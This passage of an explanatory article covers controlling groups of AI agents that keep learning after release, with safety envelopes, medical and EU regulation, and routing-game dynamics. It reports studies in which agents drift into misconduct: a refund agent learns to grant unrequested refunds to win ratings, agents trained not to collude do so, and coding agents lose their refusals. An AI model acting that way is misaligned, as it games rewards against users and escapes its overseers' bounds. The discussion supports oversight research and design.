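# Controlling groups of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

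## What changes when a group of systems keeps learning

A learning collective is a group of AI agents that interact and change their behaviour based on their own or one another's experience. Controlling one means keeping it within stated limits, both at release and after months of learning. The problem has roots in control engineering, software verification and game theory. It has become more practical as companies deploy agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, because these agents can keep notes on past work, write their own tools and read one another's messages.

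### Agents, groups and fixed designs

An agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from a human operator. For example, a customer-service program that reads complaints and issues refunds is an agent. A more exact definition helps anyone who has to check an agent. Smith, Sanders and Winter, in *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, describe an agent as a state machine. It has a set of states, some of which it may start in, a set of actions, and the transitions by which an action leads from one state to another. Their running example is a client program that works with one of two servers and is either idle or waiting for a reply, so it has four possible states. A multi-agent system is several agents that interact, and in this model its state is the list of its members' states at one moment.

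A fixed design is a system whose rule for turning inputs into actions does not change after release. Regulators of medical software use "locked" to mean much the same thing. A locked system is not necessarily predictable. According to a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, it can contain random elements or let its user change the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A program that makes random choices is still a fixed design as long as the probabilities do not change.

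The European Union's AI Act uses the term "adaptiveness". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, also defines continual learning in its glossary by comparing outputs for the same inputs before and after the system changes.

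A bound is a stated limit on behaviour that must hold before and after learning, such as "never refund an order unless the customer asks". Some bounds concern group-level properties, which describe what the agents do jointly and can't be checked by looking at one agent. A ban on price-fixing is a familiar human example, since no shop can fix prices by itself. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of agent systems, Xing and Lin (2025) warn that a group can go wrong "even when each individual agent behaves as intended". Their examples include collusion and destructive competition over shared resources.

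### Three ways a released system changes

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in AI that acts in the physical world, distinguishes change in a model's parameters from change through accumulated memory. In a group, systems can also change through information that one member leaves for the others.

**Updated weights.** Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Some systems keep adjusting them after deployment. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a training method in which a model alternately invents and solves coding problems. They ran it for 200 steps on two small models and, every ten steps, measured how often each responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. The rate gradually fell, although the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. This is an example of drift, the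 general term for gradual change in behaviour, wanted or not. A different agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training but did neither afterwards. These were laboratory tests on openly available models, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would decay in this way. A round of extra safety training did little to reverse the damage in one model, raising its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its starting level.

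Some agents learn through stored memories while their weights stay fixed. The agent writes notes on past tasks and reads them back when a new task arrives. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

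Useful experience can do similar harm. The same team let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair, then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat its memories as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

The evidence doesn't show how common this is outside the laboratory. In another of the team's experiments, several leading models of 2025 chose actions that put past ratings ahead of the user's interests in more than 60% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. However, the researchers had written those memories by hand and included the pattern that encouraged this choice. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test suite covering seven domains and 36 types of risk, also deliberately adds misleading content to the memory. Both studies show how a bad memory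 can affect a sound model, but they don't measure how often an agent left to itself develops one.

A **shared store** is any place where one agent leaves information that others later read and act on, such as a message board, a common folder or a log. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which eight agents each decide every round whether to collude, and collusion succeeds only if enough of them choose it. In one version, at least four must collude. Each colluder's capital is multiplied by 1.2 if collusion succeeds and by 0.8 if it fails, while an agent that abstains keeps what it has. After each round, all eight agents read the full record of each agent's choice and its result.

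The researchers had trained the agents not to collude. In a run that they trace in detail, five of the eight agents colluded anyway in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Their weights stayed the same between rounds, and only their shared record grew. Collusion started unusually high in that run. Training had cut the average rate to 35.7%, or fewer than three agents in eight, in games that required the same number of colluders for success. But average collusion also rose over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, the early attempts failed, all the agents read about the failures, and collusion often fell to almost nothing. A shared record can therefore spread restraint as well as misconduct, and in this game the effect depended on the early results.

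### Four questions about the same agent

Prediction, verification, testing and monitoring are easy to run together. The refund agent helps to pull them apart.

Prediction asks where behaviour will go if learning continues. Will an agent that earns praise after a refund come to refund more? Verification, in the strict sense, asks whether the system can break a bound at all, under any sequence of events that its design allows. The answer is a proof or a counterexample, and for the refund agent the proof would have to cover every memory that its customers could cause it to write. (Engineers also use the word loosely for any check against a specification.)

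Testing shows whether the system broke the bound in the cases somebody tried. The refund agent would have passed a test at round 50, and the result would have been correct then but useless ten rounds later. Monitoring shows whether the deployed system is within bounds now. The FDA glossary describes it as the regular collection and analysis of data on a deployed system to catch declining performance, misuse and safety problems. Ten queries every ten rounds would be a fairly coarse monitor, because a failure that began just after one set of queries would go undetected until the next.

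### Where the difficulty comes from

The most basic problem is that the system that runs is no longer the one somebody checked. When the FDA considered this problem in medical software, the algorithms it had cleared were typically locked, and a manufacturer who changed one would probably need a new review. According to an FDA statement, the manufacturer retrains such an algorithm at intervals, then manually verifies and validates the new version. A continuously learning algorithm has no such intervals. It changes without anyone modifying it, and its output for a given input may differ from what the FDA cleared.

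*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* calls this the "update problem" and urges regulators to rely more on continuous monitoring and less on advance plans for how an algorithm may change. The refund agent partly supports this, since hardly anyone writing such a plan would have included learning to buy good ratings. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun. The remaining option is reverification, which means checking that the bounds still hold after learning has changed the system. An agent that writes a note after every task changes with every task, so somebody has to decide which changes are worth a new check.

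*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) takes a much harder line, arguing theoretically that societies of agents which evolve in a closed loop, on feedback from one another, are inherently unsafe even when every member starts out aligned with human safety. It also makes a more modest claim, that nobody can assume such a group will stay safe as it evolves. The experiments above support the modest claim, which is enough to make reverification necessary, but they don't establish that decay is inevitable. Han and colleagues also ran a bargaining game in which one camp of agents tries to push a number up and the other tries to push it down. The game was short, but in all six rounds the agents they had trained to keep to their roles rarely broke them, while violations rose among untrained agents built on the same model.

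A second difficulty appears only in groups. Each learner's surroundings contain other learners, so its task keeps moving. The collusion game with a threshold of four shows how, with a little arithmetic. Suppose that an agent puts the chance that at least three of the other seven will collude at *p*. If it colludes, its capital grows on average by a factor of

1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.4*p*

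and if it abstains, by a factor of exactly 1. Colluding therefore pays, on average, whenever *p* is above one half. The rules of the game stay the same from round to round, but *p* does not, because it depends on what the others have learned. After a round with five colluders, every agent has seen at least four others collude, and abstaining now looks like the mistake. Language models need not do this sum, of course. Yet in the traced run the agents' written reasoning in round two does cite the five colluders of round one as grounds for expecting more.

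When a group of agents keeps learning, each agent's behavior changes the problem the others have to solve, so a solution that works now may stop working, even though it would keep working for a single agent learning in a stable environment. The group's behavior may settle, cycle or diverge, and we need to predict which will happen.

The last difficulty is the number of agents, because the possible joint states multiply with each one added. Even a single agent has many more states once its surroundings are included. The client described by Smith and colleagues has four states, or sixteen if we also record which of its two servers are down. A group can also cause harm that none of its parts would cause alone. Shao and colleagues used an automatic procedure to rearrange a coding system for better performance. The resulting design looked harmless. It made three independent attempts at each task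 and then combined them into one answer. But refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the underlying model was unchanged. The team traced part of the damage to the final step, which tended to favour the most detailed answer even when it was the most dangerous.

### The objection that nothing really changes

Smith and colleagues make a respectable argument that changing behaviour is "illusory", a point they credit to earlier work by Mohamed Gouda and Ted Herman. They argue that an adaptive program, seen as a state machine, never alters what it is capable of doing, but moves to a new state in which different actions are possible. They extend this to machine learning because, they say, a learning system is still a computer program underneath.

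In symbols, a simple fixed design computes an action *a* from an input *x*:

*a* = *f*(*x*)

A learner computes an action and a new memory *m*′ from the input and its present memory *m*:

(*a*, *m*′) = *F*(*x*, *m*)

On this view, every group that keeps learning is a fixed design with a larger state, because the function *F* never changes. For the refund agent, *x* is the customer's message and *m* is the notes on earlier customers. For a model that retrains itself, *m* includes the weights. For the eight colluders, *m* includes the common record.

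The claim is correct, but it doesn't make checking any easier, because *F* has many more cases to check than *f*. A check of *f* has to cover every input, while a check of *F* has to cover every input combined with every memory that some history could produce. If there are ten kinds of message and the system remembers its last five tasks with a good or bad rating for each, there are already 32 million cases. Customers and the other agents, rather than the operator, determine which of these cases the system encounters.

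Smith and colleagues ask what distinguishes an adaptive system from one that merely reacts, and they borrow an answer from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A state is legitimate if the system behaves as intended in it. A system is adaptive if, after an outside disturbance puts it into an illegitimate state, it is guaranteed to return to a legitimate one in a finite number of steps. They apply this definition to a cell of *n* robots that drill holes, insert screws and tighten them. When one robot can no longer do its current job, the group redistributes the jobs within *n* + 3 actions.

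This is a useful standard for recovery, but it assumes that a system in a legitimate state never leaves it on its own. The refund agent did leave, through the learning that its designers had built in. The definition could be saved by calling the customer's high rating an outside disturbance, but the agent was supposed to learn from ratings. Another of their points applies better to systems that keep learning. They reject specifications that change as the system adapts, because these lose the advantages expected of a specification.

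The first step in controlling a group of systems that keeps learning is to write down fixed bounds and decide which parts of the system learning may change. The designer then makes predictions, verifies and reverifies the system, and tests the whole group over time. The designer must also choose between central and local control. Under central control, one component observes the group and either decides for it or can overrule its members. Under local control, each agent's decisions and the limits on them depend only on the information that agent has. Once the group is running, a monitor compares its behaviour with a baseline record of what is normal. The last step is to intervene by blocking an action, handing over to a simpler controller, restoring an earlier state or stopping the group. The OpenAI agent incident of 2026 provides a case for testing the whole sequence.

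## Setting the bounds and deciding what may change

The owner of a refund agent usually starts with an aim that nobody can check as written, such as "treat customers fairly without giving money away". *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, discusses similar aims, such as "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately". Meeting these aims depends on context and on what the agent does over time, whereas simple software testing assumes that an engineer can write each requirement as an explicit input and output. Mirto and colleagues recommend contracts that limit what an agent may do on its own authority, and constraints that apply while it runs.

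### From an aim to a bound

The owner turns an aim into a bound by naming a recorded event, a limit on it, and the period the limit covers. "Don't give money away" can become "never refund an order unless the customer has asked", because both the request and the payment leave records. Those records should come from a component the agent can't edit, because an agent that summarises its own conversations could eventually learn to write "customer requested a refund" in every summary.

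A bound is always narrower than the aim behind it, so a learner can satisfy the bound and still miss the aim. An agent that has learned to get good ratings by giving refunds could keep to the rule above by hinting that customers should ask for a refund. The owner might then add "the agent never mentions a refund first", but there are many ways to hint. It is safer to put the strict bounds on consequences that software can count, such as money paid or data sent, and to check wording and manner by sampling.

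Foster (2026) gives a more general reason for this preference in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. A conventional program does what somebody specified beforehand, while an agent works out what to do as it runs. Foster argues that control therefore has to shift towards budgets, contracts and limits on authority.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide bounds into two kinds, following a distinction Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property is that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually happens. Formally, one run of a system is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and *P* is the set of acceptable runs.

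- *P* is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that makes the run acceptable.

An unrequested refund breaks a safety property at a definite moment, which the payment log records. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and no log can show that it has failed, because a complaint that has waited a month might still get its answer tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, such as "No complaint waits more than 24 hours", which is probably closer to what the owner wanted.

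Owners need both kinds of property, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property about refunds. This matters more for a learner than for a fixed design, since a learner that loses reward for each breach may learn to avoid breaches by doing nothing.

Some useful limits are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The chance of a wrongful refund is below 1 in 10,000" describes probabilities over many runs, so no single run can show whether it holds, and testers have to estimate the probability. "At most 30 refunds in any 100 consecutive complaints" is a safety property, and a simple counter can check it.

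### One agent's limit and the group's limit

Suppose a shop runs six refund agents and lets each one pay out up to £500 a day. Together they can pay out £3,000 a day. If the shop can afford only £2,000, the group can exceed that even when every agent stays within its own limit.

The shop could cut each allowance to £333, which caps the total at £1,998. It would then be enough to check each agent separately, but a busy agent would have to stop paying while five less active ones still had money left. A shared counter that records every payment avoids this waste.

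Other group-level properties are harder to split into allowances for each agent. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, the harm depended on how many agents made the same choice in the same round, so no individual allowance captures it. A ban on coordination is even harder to enforce. If all six refund agents become more generous on Monday, they may have copied one another, or they may all have handled returns from the same faulty batch of shoes. The record of their actions would look the same either way. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to replay the week with the shared store switched off and see whether the pattern remained. It is easier to bound the total or to stop agents from reading one another's refund records.

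### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of permitted states that must contain every state the system can reach under any behaviour the learner may adopt. Let *I* be the possible starting states, *Π* the set of all behaviours open to the learner, and *E* the envelope, which contains no state that breaks a bound. The requirement is

Reach(*I*, *Π*) ⊆ *E*

where Reach(*I*, *Π*) is every state that can follow from a starting state under some behaviour in *Π*, whatever customers and other outsiders do. A check of today's agent covers one member of *Π*. The envelope also has to cover the behaviours that the agent hasn't learned yet.

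Nobody can list everything that an agent built on a language model might learn to do. But Foster notes that even an agent that invents its own plans is limited by its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power. A designer can therefore let *Π* be everything the permissions allow and assume the worst case. If the envelope holds in that case, it holds however much the agent learns, provided that learning can't change the permissions.

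Take the shop's limit of £2,000 a day. The state is the total refunded so far, and the envelope is every total up to £2,000. A payment service, which the agents cannot alter, rejects any refund above £80 and approves no more refunds once the day's total reaches a threshold *T*. With a single agent, the total can pass *T* by at most one refund, so *T* = £1,920 is low enough. With six agents, all six may get approval at the same moment, before any of the payments registers. The total could then approach

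*T* + 6 × £80 = *T* + £480

and *T* has to come down to £1,520. This works whether the agents are careful, confused or colluding, because the only thing it assumes about them is that each has one payment in progress at a time. The cost is £480 of the daily allowance that the fleet can't count on using. The service could recover that money by reserving funds before it approves each payment, but the agents would then have to queue.

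An envelope protects only what its states describe. The day's total doesn't show which customers received the money, so the agents could learn to favour one group of customers without leaving the envelope. If somebody later lets the agents issue gift vouchers, the calculation no longer covers everything they can spend.

### How much learning to allow

**No learning.** Freezing the system keeps the original check relevant, but the operator has to freeze the agents' notes and the shared store as well as the weights. Frozen agents can't correct mistakes that come to light after release, and their knowledge goes out of date. In experiments, agents with static memory have fallen behind as the world changed. If new products and policies make 2% of an agent's remaining valid notes obsolete each month, about 22% of its original notes (1 − 0.98¹²) are wrong after a year. Freezing also does less for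 a group than for a lone system, because a frozen agent surrounded by learners still meets new situations.

**Updates in tested batches.** The agents collect experience, but it doesn't affect their behaviour until somebody has tested and released it, so the fleet's design is fixed between releases. The agents adapt more slowly, and a harmful lesson still gets through if no test case exposes it. Updates can also create mixtures that nobody has tested. If six identical agents update one at a time, the fleet passes through five mixtures of old and new versions, and a test of the fully updated fleet covers none of them.

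With **continuous learning inside limits**, the agents change as they work while an envelope restricts the results. This suits surroundings that change faster than anyone can test. It also relies most on the envelope, since anything the envelope doesn't cover can drift. There is little research on how long a check of such a system stays valid. Mirto and colleagues classified only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about validity over time, compared with 105 about behaviour, though these counts don't measure the papers' quality.

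An operator can choose a different level for each part of the system. Notes that affect a single customer can change continuously if the worst outcome they could cause stays inside the envelope. Changes to anything that other agents read should be tested and released in batches, because a shared store can spread one agent's bad lesson to all of them. The permissions and bounds should stay frozen, since the envelope depends on them.

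### Change control plans for medical devices

American medical regulation offers a developed model of batch learning. The FDA defines a predetermined change control plan as documentation of the modifications that will be made to a device and of how the manufacturer will assess them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

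- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, along with the measures that reduce those risks.

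The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance is not binding. Its August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

Baumhardt (2025), a specialist in device regulation, writes in the commentary *Small Change* that a plan should contain a limited number of changes and state whether each is manual or automatic, when it will happen and what share of the devices in use will receive it. An automatic update can therefore be included, but only if the manufacturer can describe it beforehand. "The software will learn from experience" would not be specific enough.

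The FDA counts improvement through repeated modification, including learning from real-world data, among the greatest potential benefits of AI. A plan appeals to manufacturers because it keeps much of that benefit without giving up review. But a manufacturer can plan only for the changes it foresees, as the refund agent example showed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has similar provisions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. A shop's refund agents would probably fall outside this class, but the rules are still a useful template.

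*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the rule on feedback loops. Under paragraph 4, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must mitigate any such loops. The refund agent's pursuit of good ratings came from such a loop.

The rule sets no numerical limit on feedback, so a developer still has to set its own. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally. A robustness guideline from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, offers some practical help. Its section on systems that continue to learn covers types of degradation and plans to mitigate them.

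Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

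Whether continuous learning can satisfy Article 43(4) depends largely on what "pre-determined" means. A provider cannot know exactly which notes a learner will write, but it can set limits in advance on what those notes may cause. If authorities accept such limits, a well-built safety envelope would meet much of the requirement. If they expect the provider to name the resulting behaviour, continuous learning will rarely qualify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published by the think tank CERRE in June 2026, reports that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification.

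The two provisions now apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies Article 15 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, and the amendment changed only that article's third paragraph. Article 43(4) therefore appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, although there is little to assess until the postponed requirements take effect.

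High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Neither the amended transitional rule nor the recital explaining it addresses whether a system can change its own design by learning.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA, the American regulator, treats "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to change, as different problems. EASA, its European counterpart, limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that are frozen at approval. A manufacturer can retrain such a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the concept paper does not cover approval of systems that learn in flight.

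The AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act has limited direct application in some sectors, including civil aviation, and relies on sectoral law to apply its requirements there. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take account of the Act's technical requirements when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15, which has a rule on feedback loops, but not Article 43(4), so aviation law will need to set out for itself which learned changes require a new approval.

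### Products that learn from one another

None of these regimes offers a worked-out method for a group of separate products that learn from one another. An FDA plan is part of a submission for one device, although that device may contain several AI functions. Article 43(4) concerns one system and the changes its provider determined. Article 15(4) comes closest, because it also requires resilience to faults that arise from interaction with "other systems", but it doesn't explain how to assess several systems that are all changing. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for the kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers systems that learn from their environment and another includes agentic AI, but none covers groups.

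Suppose six products work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, and each is allowed to raise its output for a given input by up to 10%. If all six use their full allowance, the final output rises by a factor of 1.1⁶, or about 1.77. Nobody has approved a 77% increase, yet every product has stayed within its approved plan. If the last product also feeds the first, the change can pass through the chain again.

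A company that supplies all six could present them as one system and set a bound on the final output, but with six suppliers, nobody clearly has a duty to do so. The problem has reached the policy discussion, since CERRE's cases of substantial modification include a medical device used together with other AI systems.

### An example plan for six refund agents

The plan below adapts the FDA's approach to the shop's fleet. All the figures are invented. The six agents handle 600 complaints a day. At approval, they gave refunds for 20% of them, averaging £10 each, or £1,200 a day in total.

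| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| What never changes | Weights, tools, payment permissions, bounds and tests. No agent can write to any of them. |
| Hard bounds | No refund without a logged request, and none above £80. The fleet pays out less than £2,000 a day, so the payment service stops approving refunds at £1,520. No complaint waits more than 24 hours for an answer or a transfer to a person. |
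| What may change continuously | Notes on an open case. Only the agent on that case can read them, and the system deletes them when the case closes. |
| What may change weekly | The shared file of lessons, by at most 20 new lessons. No lesson may refer to customer ratings. |
| How far behaviour may move | The refund rate may move 1 percentage point from the last release and 3 points from the approved 20%. The rate includes refunds that the payment service blocks. |
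| Test before release | All six agents run together in a copy of the shop, for long enough to act on the new lessons. Some test customers praise refunds and others never ask for one. The test is repeated with two updated agents and four old ones. To pass, the fleet must break no hard bound and keep its refund rate within the limits. |
| Release | Two agents for three days, then the other four. |
| Trigger for going back | Any breach of a hard bound, or a seven-day refund rate outside 17–23%. The duty manager restores the last approved lessons on all six agents that day and clears the open-case notes written since the release. |
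| What ends the plan | A new model, a new tool, a seventh agent, or access to the shared file for another company's agent. Each needs a new review. |

The limit on total movement matters as much as the weekly one. If the refund rate may rise by one point a week with no overall cap, it could go from 20% to 46% in six months without any single release looking unusual.

The trigger uses a seven-day rate because daily rates are noisy. With 600 independent complaints a day and a true rate of 20%, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 600), or about 1.6 percentage points. The daily rate would leave the 17–23% range by chance about one day in fifteen. Over seven days, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 points, and false alarms become very rare.

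Using a seven-day figure slows the response. If the rate suddenly jumped to 30%, the figure would take three days to cross 23%. But at £10 a refund, the agents would be trying to pay £1,800 a day, so the payment service would stop them at £1,520 on the first day. Blocked refunds therefore have to count towards the rate, or the payment service would hide part of the change that the trigger is supposed to detect.

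The ban on lessons about ratings breaks the loop that corrupted the refund agent in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. But the agents could still learn to pursue another sign of approval, such as a customer's thanks. The test customers who praise refunds are meant to catch this, and the rarer the failure the shop wants to detect, the more test runs it needs.

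## Predicting what a group of learners will do

The shop's plan for its refund agents ends as soon as anyone adds a seventh agent, even if it is a copy of the other six. This limit is reasonable because in some groups the number of learners alone determines whether behaviour settles down, even when every member follows the same simple rule. Traffic on two roads is a good example because a single number describes the state of the whole group.

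### A thousand drivers and two routes

Every morning, 1,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each car adds 0.06 minutes to everyone's journey on route 1 and 0.04 minutes on route 2. If a share *x* of the drivers takes route 1, that route takes 60*x* minutes and route 2 takes 40(1 − *x*) minutes. Both take 24 minutes when *x* = 0.4. This split is a Nash equilibrium, which means no driver can save time by switching alone. It also gives the lowest average journey time.

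The drivers don't know the equilibrium and have to learn their way towards it. Suppose they use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. Each driver keeps a weight for each route and picks a route with a probability proportional to its weight. In the evening, an app shows how long both routes took, and the driver cuts each route's weight by about 5.8% for every minute (that is, multiplies it by e^−0.06). The slower route loses more weight, so fewer drivers take it the next day. If all the drivers start with the same weights, the next day's share is

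*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)·exp(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the equilibrium share, 0.4, and *a* measures how strongly the whole group reacts to an error. The value of *a* is the learning rate times the number of drivers times the sum of the two costs per car, or 0.06 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 6.

### Where stability ends

The rule is easier to analyse with *L* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds that a driver takes route 1. It then becomes

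*L*′ = *L* − *a*(*x* − *b*)

Suppose the share is off equilibrium by a small amount *d*. The corresponding error in *L* is *d*/(*b*(1 − *b*)). The update subtracts *ad* from it, and multiplying the result by *b*(1 − *b*) turns it back into an error in the share:

*d*′ = (1 − *a*·*b*(1 − *b*))·*d*

The factor in front of *d* is the slope of the rule at equilibrium. Errors shrink from day to day if the slope lies between −1 and 1, which requires

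*a* < 2/(*b*(1 − *b*))

For *b* = 0.4 the limit is about 8.3. With 1,000 drivers, *a* is 6 and the slope is −0.44, so each day's error is a little under half the size of the previous day's and on the other side of equilibrium. If traffic grows to 3,333 drivers who learn as before, *a* rises to 20 and the slope is −3.8. Both groups in the table start from an even split.

| Day | Share on route 1, 1,000 drivers (*a* = 6) | Share on route 1, 3,333 drivers (*a* = 20) |
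|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 41.9% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 39.1% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 39.8% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 40.1% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 58.6% |

The larger group approaches a four-day cycle of roughly 58%, 3%, 98% and almost 0%, and never returns to 40%. Each driver responds sensibly to yesterday's times, but they overshoot because they all respond at once. Connected adaptive controllers can destabilise one another in a similar way.

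The change comes at about 1,390 drivers. Each driver is the same above and below that number, so testing one driver, or a few hundred, would not reveal the problem. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) call this limit the system's carrying capacity. They show that lowering the learning rate raises the limit but never removes it, because enough extra traffic cancels the effect of any fixed reduction.

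An operator who doesn't know the learning rule can estimate the slope by experiment. For example, the operator could divert enough of the 1,000 drivers to raise route 1's share from 40% to 45% for a day. The drivers' own weights still favour a 40% share, but that evening everyone sees that route 1 was slower, and the next day its share is 33.1%. The 5-point push has caused a 6.9-point reaction the other way. An ordinary 5-point error would also be present in the weights, so the reaction would be subtracted from it, which gives an estimated slope of 1 − 6.9/5, or about −0.39. This is close to the exact value of −0.44. If the reaction were nearly twice as large as the push, the slope would be near −1, and the operator should be wary of adding drivers. In real traffic, the operator would have to repeat the experiment to separate the response from daily noise.

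### A normal average with much longer journeys

The average share on route 1 is still predictable when the daily share isn't. Adding up the changes in *L* over *T* days gives

average of *x* − *b* = (*L*₀ − *L*_T) / (*aT*)

Chotibut and colleagues prove that the share eventually stays within a range that excludes 0% and 100%, unless everyone starts on the same route. *L* therefore stays within limits too. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so the average approaches *b*. The four-day cycle above does average 40%.

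Journey times don't average out in this way. With *N* drivers, the mean journey on a given day takes

0.1*N*·((*x* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)) minutes

Because the term is squared, the average journey takes longer whether the share is above or below *b*. Over many days, the average journey time is 1 + Var(*x*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)) times the equilibrium time, where Var(*x*) is the average squared distance of the share from *b*. With 3,333 drivers, each journey would take 80 minutes at equilibrium. In the four-day cycle, Var(*x*) is about 0.166 and the average journey takes 135 minutes.

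A monitor could easily miss this. Over the cycle, route 1 carries an average of 40% of the traffic, and both routes take 80 minutes on average. But each route is jammed on exactly the days when most drivers take it. Checking a bound on average load would not reveal the problem, so the operator also needs a bound on the daily peak or on the time that drivers actually spend travelling.

### When small differences grow

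A four-day cycle is unpleasant but predictable. With 4,000 drivers, *a* is 24 and the cycle loses its regularity over the first few weeks. Two forecasts that start with 50.0% and 50.1% of drivers on route 1, a difference of four drivers, stay within about one percentage point of each other for eight days. They differ by 6 points on day 12 and 13 points on day 16. On day 20, one is 36% and the other 68%. Because the gap grows this fast, counting the drivers ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about eight days.

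Calculating a path for twenty days can't prove that it is chaotic, but Li and Yorke proved a theorem about systems described by a single number. If such a system has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again without settling into any cycle. Chotibut and colleagues prove that a three-day cycle always appears in the route game if traffic grows enough, except when the equilibrium is an even split. For *b* = 0.4, it appears when *a* reaches about 27, or 4,500 drivers.

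A system can be chaotic under this definition even if many starting points lead to a regular cycle. When drivers are split evenly between the two routes at equilibrium, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. This is hardly better for the drivers, because in very heavy traffic nearly all of them take the same route one day and the other route the next, and the average journey time approaches twice its equilibrium value.

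The results for identical drivers also hold when drivers differ, so variety does not necessarily damp the swings. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models drivers with different learning rates and initial preferences. If all types learn slowly enough, the group converges. If all learn fast enough and the routes differ in cost, it becomes chaotic. In one simulation, a group with 999 types of driver still moves erratically.

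In a varied population, the long-run share across all learners stays at *b*, but the average for each type can settle at a different value. Even when learning is slow, the types can split the routes in infinitely many ways, and the group's starting point and learning rates determine which split it reaches. Someone who has to show that the system treats two types of driver alike therefore can't rely on the population average.

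### How common the problem is

The route game becomes unstable only when learners take large steps, but learning in rock-paper-scissors can be chaotic without them. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two players who gradually use a move more when it does better than their average. The model treats learning as continuous, so each adjustment is infinitely small. When ties were worth nothing, the players' strategies followed regular paths. When one player gained a quarter of the value of a win from each tie and the other lost the same amount, three of the five starting points with reported measurements led to chaos. When the amount was half the value of a win, four did.

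Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together in this game that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. The players still win the same amount on average as at the Nash equilibrium, but their winnings vary more from round to round. Sato and colleagues also suggest why capable learners might end up in chaos. A player who could extrapolate would exploit any regular pattern in an opponent's learning, so such patterns should not last long among good extrapolators. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, more capable agents may not be easier to predict.

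A single awkward game says little about games in general. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, therefore generated games at random, each with two players and 50 possible moves. Every player keeps a score *Q* for each move and updates it after each round:

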